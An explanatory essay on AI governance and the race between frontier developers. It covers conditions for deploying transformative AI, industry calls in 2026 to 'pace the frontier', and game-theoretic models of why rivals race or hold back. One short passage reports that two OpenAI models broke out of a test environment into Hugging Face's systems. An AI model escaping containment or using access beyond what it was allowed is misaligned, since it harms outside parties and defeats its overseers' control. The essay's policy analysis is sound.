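# Conditions for deploying transformative AI while developers race

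## Transformative AI, deployment and the race between developers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as electricity or the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These five are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They compete for customers, money and staff, and many of the people who run them now say that this competition is itself a danger because it rewards speed and leaves little time to check the result. One response is to set conditions that must hold before anyone deploys a transformative system. Whether companies in a race could or would meet such conditions is an old question in AI governance that became public in the summer of 2026.

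Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, not by how it works or how intelligent it is. People often use the term interchangeably with "general-purpose AI" and "superintelligence", which mean different things. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as translating, programming and drafting contracts, whereas older systems did one. The chatbots of 2022 were already general-purpose, but society carried on much as before. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could transform society without being superintelligent, just as electricity did without being intelligent at all. A few million copies of a system about as good as a competent engineer might remake an economy.

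Nobody has shown that AI will have effects on this scale, though the forecast has serious backers. More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed "We Must Act Now", a statement dated 13 July 2026. The law firm CMS (2026) summarises it as a warning of change that could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and arrive much faster. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites progress in programming. He writes that AI models struggled to produce a single coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the large AI companies.

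### Training, internal deployment and release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge body of text and tasks. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer uses the model in its own work, including AI research, before or without any public release. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to customers or the public. In everyday speech "deployment" tends to mean release alone, and policy has often followed that usage. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk assessments Anthropic has long wanted governments to require were for commercially released models.

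Suppose a law forbids releasing a model until it passes a safety test. A developer finishes model A in January and uses it to write code and run experiments for model B. By June, B is ready and starts work on model C. The developer has released nothing, so the law has never applied. Yet its models have advanced by a generation, with another in development, and any hidden fault in A could have spread to B during those five months. If the developer then submits C for testing, the testers see the finished model but not how it was made.

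In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors with less and less human involvement. Part of this process is already happening. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Code is only part of research, so the figure probably overstates how much of the work of building the next Claude is done by Claude.

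Internal use can also hurt outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said one of them was an internal research prototype it never intended to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so even the strictest pre-release testing would not have covered it.

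A developer can slow down at any of these stages, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay at each. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones, and said the wait could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, as Parekh also points out. Anthropic may have practical reasons for starting low, but accepting two weeks alone while proposing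 two or three months for all is much what one would expect of a company with rivals close behind it.

### What the pressure consists of

In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible because there is a reward for beating rivals. The most obvious reward is revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market (all the sales it could in principle win). If even a small part of that is real, a few months' lead is worth a great deal.

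Investors also put pressure on developers, because they pay for computing long before it brings in revenue. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for a slowdown. Martin adds that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US economic output the following year, so a decision to slow down would affect much more than the companies that made it. Share prices do not always fall when a developer shows restraint. Anthropic was already public when it announced its November delays, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% that morning, though this is only one morning's reaction to a fairly short delay of six weeks.

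Developers also compete for talent. Karpf reports advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year, and offers to top engineers from its competitors in the eight or nine figures. A company that falls behind has trouble matching such offers and loses prestige, which matters to researchers who could work anywhere. Amodei argues that these two pressures can also push towards safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this concession that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to run its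 race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both. Even on Amodei's account, then, companies that compete on safety practices still compete on speed.

National rivalry is different because no domestic law can remove it. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious risk to national security (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Axios adds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are closing the gap.

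### The July 2026 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major lab announced such a pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers themselves published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that has since gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need a way to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated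 slowdown do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop these tools.

*Pacing the Frontier* does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan notes. It specifies no speed limit, no warning sign that would trigger one, no body to decide and no penalty. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. Some of the vagueness probably helped attract signatures, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios. In personal comments attached to the statement, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence warns that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he would like the labs to start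 designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, raises a different objection in her comment on the statement. She writes that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. She sees the obstacle as a "mindless race without assurances" that the technology is safe, that someone governs it and that it serves the public interest. Her objection would also apply to a slow race without those assurances.

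Her list divides the problem well, because a developer could supply any one of the assurances and still lack the others. Safety concerns whether the system can cause serious harm, through misuse or by acting against its developer's intentions. Governance concerns who, outside the developer, can check the system and stop it. A model might be safe even if the public had only the company's word for it. A safe model under close supervision could still fail the public interest, for instance if it put many people out of work and its owners kept the gains.

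### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

About six weeks after the statement, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei turned its request into a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might do if they were more capable. Pacing, as he defines it, lets training continue but limits the growth of capability to a rate that safety work and oversight can match. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the best hope is to slow development enough to get the safeguards right.

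The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
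3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". Altman followed at 12.30, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Only Altman added a promise, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk's reply did not commit xAI to anything specific.

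David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they did not, everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the regulated companies. By the end of November, Anthropic had a partial answer. It had announced its delays and begun work with embedded evaluators, a measure of the kind a White House accord had meanwhile urged on the whole industry, but steps two and three depend on other people.

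### Condition, assurance and enforcement

People arguing over plans like this one often conflate conditions, assurances and enforcement, which are easier to judge separately. A condition is what must hold. An assurance is evidence, or a binding arrangement, that justifies confidence that the condition holds. Enforcement is what happens if the condition does not hold.

Aircraft certification combines a safety condition, assurance that the aircraft meets it, and the power to enforce it. The condition is that a twin-engined airliner must be able to continue its take-off safely if an engine fails at a critical moment. For assurance, the manufacturer cuts an engine in test flights and gives the data to a regulator, whose engineers review it. Airlines may not carry passengers in the aircraft until the regulator issues a certificate, and the regulator can ground the fleet if a fault turns up later.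 Without the test flights, passengers would have only the manufacturer's word that the aircraft meets the condition. If no certificate were required, a manufacturer behind schedule could file the test report and start selling.

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Outside testers would examine every model above a computing-power threshold for its usefulness in cyberattacks and bioweapons, the risk of losing control of it, and its ability to automate AI research. The government could block an unsafe release. This would provide assurance and enforcement, but the power to block releases would not cover a model that its developer never releases.

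The September plan is weaker on enforcement, at least in its first step. Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent for his embedded evaluators. Karpf objects that supervisors are in the banks only because the government puts them there and can impose ruinous fines. Without that, he expects the industry to capture its monitors. Amodei does call on governments to make the other frontier developers match Anthropic's commitment, so he and Karpf disagree less than Karpf's tone suggests. Until a government acts, though, an evaluator at Anthropic who finds a broken promise can report it, and the company decides what to do next.

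Aviation offers less help with the conditions themselves. Engineers know what an engine failure is, and they have decades of accidents to learn from. "Safe" is not yet a testable condition for a model that can write software, advise a chemist and help train its successor, and it won't be until someone specifies the use, the harm and the acceptable level of risk. The same is true of Weidinger's other two demands, and "serving the public interest" is probably the furthest from being testable.

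## Why each developer takes more risk than all of them want

Weidinger's phrase "mindless race" suggests carelessness, but the usual argument about racing does not depend on it. It is about developers who understand the danger, would all prefer a slower race, and speed up anyway. It has four premises:

1. The developer that arrives first wins a prize, such as the largest share of the market.
2. Safety work costs speed.
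3. A disaster harms every developer, whoever causes it.
4. No developer can bind the others to go slower.

Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a disaster would wipe out all three. Each can skip a month of testing. Skipping adds 3 percentage points to the chance of disaster but puts the developer a month ahead, which earns it $50 billion in business taken from the other two. The added risk costs the developer only $30 billion on average (3% of $1 trillion), so it skips the month. The other two reason the same way. Since all three skip, nobody gets ahead or gains the $50 billion, and the chance of disaster is about 9 points higher, which costs each developer about $90 billion on average.

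The developers take more risk than they all want only if every premise holds. Without a prize, a developer would gain nothing by skipping the tests, and if testing took no time, nobody would need to skip it. A developer that had to answer for its rivals' losses as well as its own would compare $90 billion with $50 billion and run the tests. All three would sign an enforceable contract if they could, though antitrust law might forbid it.

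A developer can pause alone, but its pause does not bind the others. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, argued that survival depends on coordinating a slowdown.

The example leaves out everyone who does not own an AI company. They would suffer from a disaster too, so even the level of risk that developers would choose together may be too high for the public.

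### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a game simple enough to solve on paper. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions.

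Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

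For example, two teams might have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and both know these numbers. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins and gets 1, and the weaker gets 0.5. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, and an almost 80% chance of getting 1 is better than a certain 0.5. The stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and both keep cutting until the stronger team's safety level reaches 0.4. At that point, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2 to win, so its expected payoff would be less than the 0.2 it gets by losing (half of 0.4).

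The stronger team still wins, as it would have if neither had cut anything, but there is now a 60% chance of disaster. The stronger team's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the weaker team's from 0.5 to 0.2.

When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is always the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same two teams would face an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.2, they would face none. Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, with μ set to 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

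| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams nearly always does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, so that skill matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

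Knowing more about capability can lead developers to take more risk. Teams that know nothing about capability choose precautions suited to an average race, whereas two teams that know they are nearly level will take almost no precautions. This complicates the case for more openness among developers, but it concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which is different from knowledge of who is taking precautions.

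Nobody knows the value of μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the model does show what might help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the two teams above each pledge half, and value a donated dollar at 80 cents. The gap between winning and losing narrows, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the winner's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both teams are better off, even after the donation. The pledge would be hard to enforce, because a winner with transformative AI may be powerful enough to ignore it.

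### Why drug companies do not race like this

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't abandon safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and an accident can ruin a company's reputation. In the trillion-dollar example, adding $25 billion of expected damages to the developer's own $30 billion loss would be enough to make it run the tests.

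Askell and colleagues doubt that these forces are strong enough for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and waiting to see which systems fail does not help if the failure is irreversible. The developer may also misjudge the danger, and many of the victims would not be its customers. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so a developer worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. Regulators may not understand the technology, and companies can move abroad. Markets and courts therefore probably work better on small, frequent, traceable harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than on large, irreversible disasters.

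Liability could still help if developers pledged to share profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats liability and profit sharing as complements because liability raises the cost of deploying an unsafe system and sharing reduces the reward for deploying first.

The size of that reward is in doubt. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clear, and that some studies find latecomers often do better than pioneers. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead indefinitely. The progress of open-weight models also suggests that a lead may not last long. But even a short lead is worth having, so this doubt only weakens the argument.

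Developers may also take less risk if they trust one another. Suppose two careful developers get 10 each and two careless ones get 4 each. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 8. A developer then does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful too is more than two-thirds. If liability cut the reward for exploiting a careful rival from 8 to 6, that chance would only have to be more than half. In the general version by Askell and colleagues, developers have more reason to be careful when they trust one another more, or when any of the four payoffs changes to make care more attractive or carelessness less so.

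### The price of a month's delay

These arguments show the direction of the pressure on developers, but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size in months and percentages. Its model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developers do.

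Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has happened yet. State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how much capability grows. A developer that used the same model for a year would face twelve months of state hazard and no step hazard. The total hazard is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the rate at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

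Delay therefore gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from an extra month the value of a month. At racing speed, an extra month removes about 10.8 percentage points of hazard through learning and adds about 2.6 through longer exposure, for a net value of just over 8 percentage points. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, the value would be negative and there would be no reason to wait. This case for delay therefore shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks current safety research is mostly useless.

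A developer waits only if a month is valuable enough to clear what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

Nr + κ(N−1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and the developers keep the rest whoever wins. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At these values, a developer a full year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize.

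If one of the three developers arrives a month sooner, it receives its profits earlier, which is worth 0.25% of its expected value. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth another 2.5%, for a total gain of 2.75%. Arriving sooner adds danger, but this developer's models produce only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. A single developer will therefore wait only if the safety gained from all three waiting a month is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In the formula, Nr contributes 0.75% and κ(N−1)π contributes 7.5%.

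A common rule limits every developer at once, so nobody loses ground to a rival and the hazard from all of them falls together. The discount rate is then the only reason not to wait, so the industry would wait whenever a month's delay was worth more than 0.25%. When developers race, that threshold is 33 times as high. In this calibration, a month's delay becomes more valuable the faster everyone is going, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

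| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on research, and set κ so that the model produces that figure. The model therefore calculates only how much a common rule would help if a race took 18 months and carried a 75% risk. It isn't evidence for either number.

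The common rule is also more drastic than "69 months" suggests, because spending 0.06% of computing on research is close to stopping. Takeoff still finishes because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold, but this assumes that someone would keep paying for the chips while AI barely improved. A government seems more likely to try the version with a 12-month limit, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

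### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan attributes the gap between the 75% risk and the 6% risk under the common rule to two forces, the contest for the prize and each developer's disregard for the harm to its rivals. The share attributed to each force depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers first take their rivals' losses fully into account, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

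The contest for the prize and developers' disregard for their rivals' losses multiply each other's effects. The racing hurdle is three times the sum of 0.25% and 2.5%, or 8.25%. Without the contest, it would be three times 0.25%, or 0.75%. If developers kept competing but cared about their rivals' losses, it would be 2.75%. Either change removes the part of the hurdle that depends on both forces, so whichever is counted first gets the credit for that part. The 91% figure is therefore correct but misleading on its own. The multiplication is good news for policy because sharing the prize or imposing liability could each lower the hurdle a lot without the other.

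Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule, and the common rule would cut the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first but 44% on average across orderings, so on average the neglected harm to rivals becomes the larger part. The calibration breaks down below a risk of about 12%, because delay is then worth so little that developers would devote more than half their computing to research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%, although they didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed. Developers still race in the milder cases, but there is less risk for a common rule to remove.

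### More developers

In Gan's model, as the number of developers rises from two to three to four, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6% a month, and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75% to 81%. Both rise because each new developer is another rival to take the prize from, and because each developer is responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard. The model assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

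Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Gan's newcomers bring their own computing power, whereas the firms in this model divide a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the pool goes into speed. Above a certain number, the firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

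Regulators have a reason to be careful with limits on computing power, because the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources speeds up development but can also make it safer, because some of the extra goes into safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make the outcome more dangerous.

In all three models, a race with more developers is more dangerous, apart from the one exception in Armstrong and colleagues' version. Because the models differ in most of their assumptions, this agreement is some evidence that crowding increases the danger. None of them covers in much depth what leaving this technology to one or two companies would mean for society.

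### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, complete openness would end the race without any limit on speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward equally, so it would win no customers. It would also have no reason to discount the danger, because its work would change the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. Research in the model falls to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule.

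Gan lists several ways real publication would fall short. If findings came out late, the developer that made them would keep a head start. Developers could do some of their research in private. Foreign rivals could read whatever was published. Developers would be especially tempted to keep secrets, because one that withheld its own findings while reading everyone else's would be better placed than in an ordinary race. So openness on this scale would itself need a common rule. The model also covers only the risk that AI escapes control, not the risk that published findings help someone build a weapon.

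A more serious problem is that Gan's result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which equally capable teams are the most dangerous. When no team is ahead, any team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others, so safety falls to zero. Gan gets the opposite result by fixing safety spending at 5% and having everyone arrive on the same day. Real developers with identical findings could still skip tests to deploy first. Publishing all findings might therefore end the race in research but intensify the race to deploy, unless deployment had its own conditions.

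The AI Futures Project suggests a narrower rule, under which the government would require developers to spend part of their computing, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish nearly all the results. If a developer used this computing to improve its models' capabilities instead, its competitors would share the benefit without using any of their own computing, so it would have little reason to cheat. But developers might keep their best code out of the experiments for fear of leaks, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter.

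### Holding back alone

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two do not have to follow, they reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the one developer cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%.

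If one developer slows down, its rivals might not. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors will become more cautious too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so slowing down slightly has no effect on rivals.

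Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each developer gains as much by speeding up as it did before. Audits could still reduce risk by making safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

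Another of Gan's calculations is harder to believe. If every developer raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing, the risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if they also followed a common rule. The developers would respond by raising capability research to 75%, leaving no computing for their customers. They lose nothing by this in Gan's model, which counts only what a developer is worth at the end of takeoff, but real developers need the revenue. The Accord may therefore do somewhat more good than this calculation suggests, though it still doesn't change the reward for arriving first.

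The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the assumption that mutual restraint must break down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and its probability is above 10%, a developer that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. It would need assurance that the rival was complying, but no threat of punishment. The essay considers only whether to build, while real developers also choose how fast to go. In Gan's model, if everyone else kept to the pace set by a common rule, a developer would still gain by going slightly faster, even with a 75% risk at full speed, because a small acceleration adds little danger. Gan's model seems closer to the position of today's companies, but its developers choose one pace and keep it. They cannot respond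 when a rival speeds up, as firms can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

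## When rival developers slow down of their own accord

Developers that can respond to one another have a reason for restraint that Gan's developers lack. If one speeds up, the others can follow, and it loses the safety it had while everyone held back. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The two economists ask whether rivals who care only about profit could slow down without such an agreement. In their models, rivals sometimes can, if disaster is likely enough and each firm can see what the other is doing.

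### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed in September, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed rises faster than the threshold.

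The risk of disaster is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk stays level or rises as that firm moves further from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. An extra unit of its own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and an extra unit of its rival's lowers it by a proportion β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

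Suppose the firms discount future profit at 10% a year, α − β is 5%, g is 0.4, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both start on the threshold and pace along it, they advance 0.4 units a year and their profits grow by 2% a year, so each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 5% a year, but the hazard reduces their value just as a higher discount rate would, so each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + hazard) times its current annual profit.

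| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria if α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 5% a year | 12.5 | 10.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% a year | 12.5 | 7.7 | Pacing only |

The two columns of values show which path the firms would pick if they chose together. But they choose separately, so the last column requires a further argument. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while its rival's stays the same.

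Pacing breaks down if a firm does better by racing. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of joint racing, because the worst its rival can do is race as well. When the hazard is below 3%, that value is more than the firm gets from pacing, so no understanding to pace could last. Above 3%, the firms can keep pacing under the threat that if either one races, both will race from then on. At a hazard of 5%, a firm that raced would get 10 instead of the 12.5 it gets from pacing.

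Racing breaks down if a firm would rather wait even though its rival won't. Here α matters by itself. If α is 10%, a leader that spends a year on the threshold advances 0.4 units instead of 1. Losing those 0.6 units reduces its later profit by about 6%, but it avoids a year of hazard. It avoids the hazard only while it is ahead, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is in front. Against a rival that always races, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 6%.

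In general, the cutoffs for the hazard are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium. Between the two, either racing or pacing can happen. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

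The claim that racing is inevitable is true at a hazard of 2% and wrong at 8%. In the middle region, at a hazard of 5%, both firms prefer to pace, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race, so belief in the claim is self-fulfilling.

### How far behind safety can be

Under the pacing strategy, firms slow down only from some starting points. In the example with a 5% hazard, two tied firms above the threshold would pause for up to about 3.7 years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer than that, they would race, because during a pause their existing models stay dangerous and their profits stop growing. Developers who wait too long to slow down can therefore lose their reason to do so.

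Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the cutoffs in the example would halve, to 1.5% and 3%, and pacing would be the only one of the two equilibria left at a hazard of 5%. The firms in the model cannot speed up this research, because nothing they do changes how fast the threshold moves. Real developers employ many of the people who do safety research, so they can improve their own chances of cooperating.

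The weakest assumption is probably that both firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. People who run AI companies give estimates of the danger that differ by far more than 3% and 6% do. A developer that puts the hazard at 2% will race no matter how patient its rival is, and the rival may then have to race too. The model also has only two firms. However, it counts a disaster only as lost profit, and executives who also care about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

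### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up. In practice, a developer may learn months late that a rival has broken away, because the rival can deploy its models internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the other firm sees nothing. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead. When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but it cannot undo that lead.

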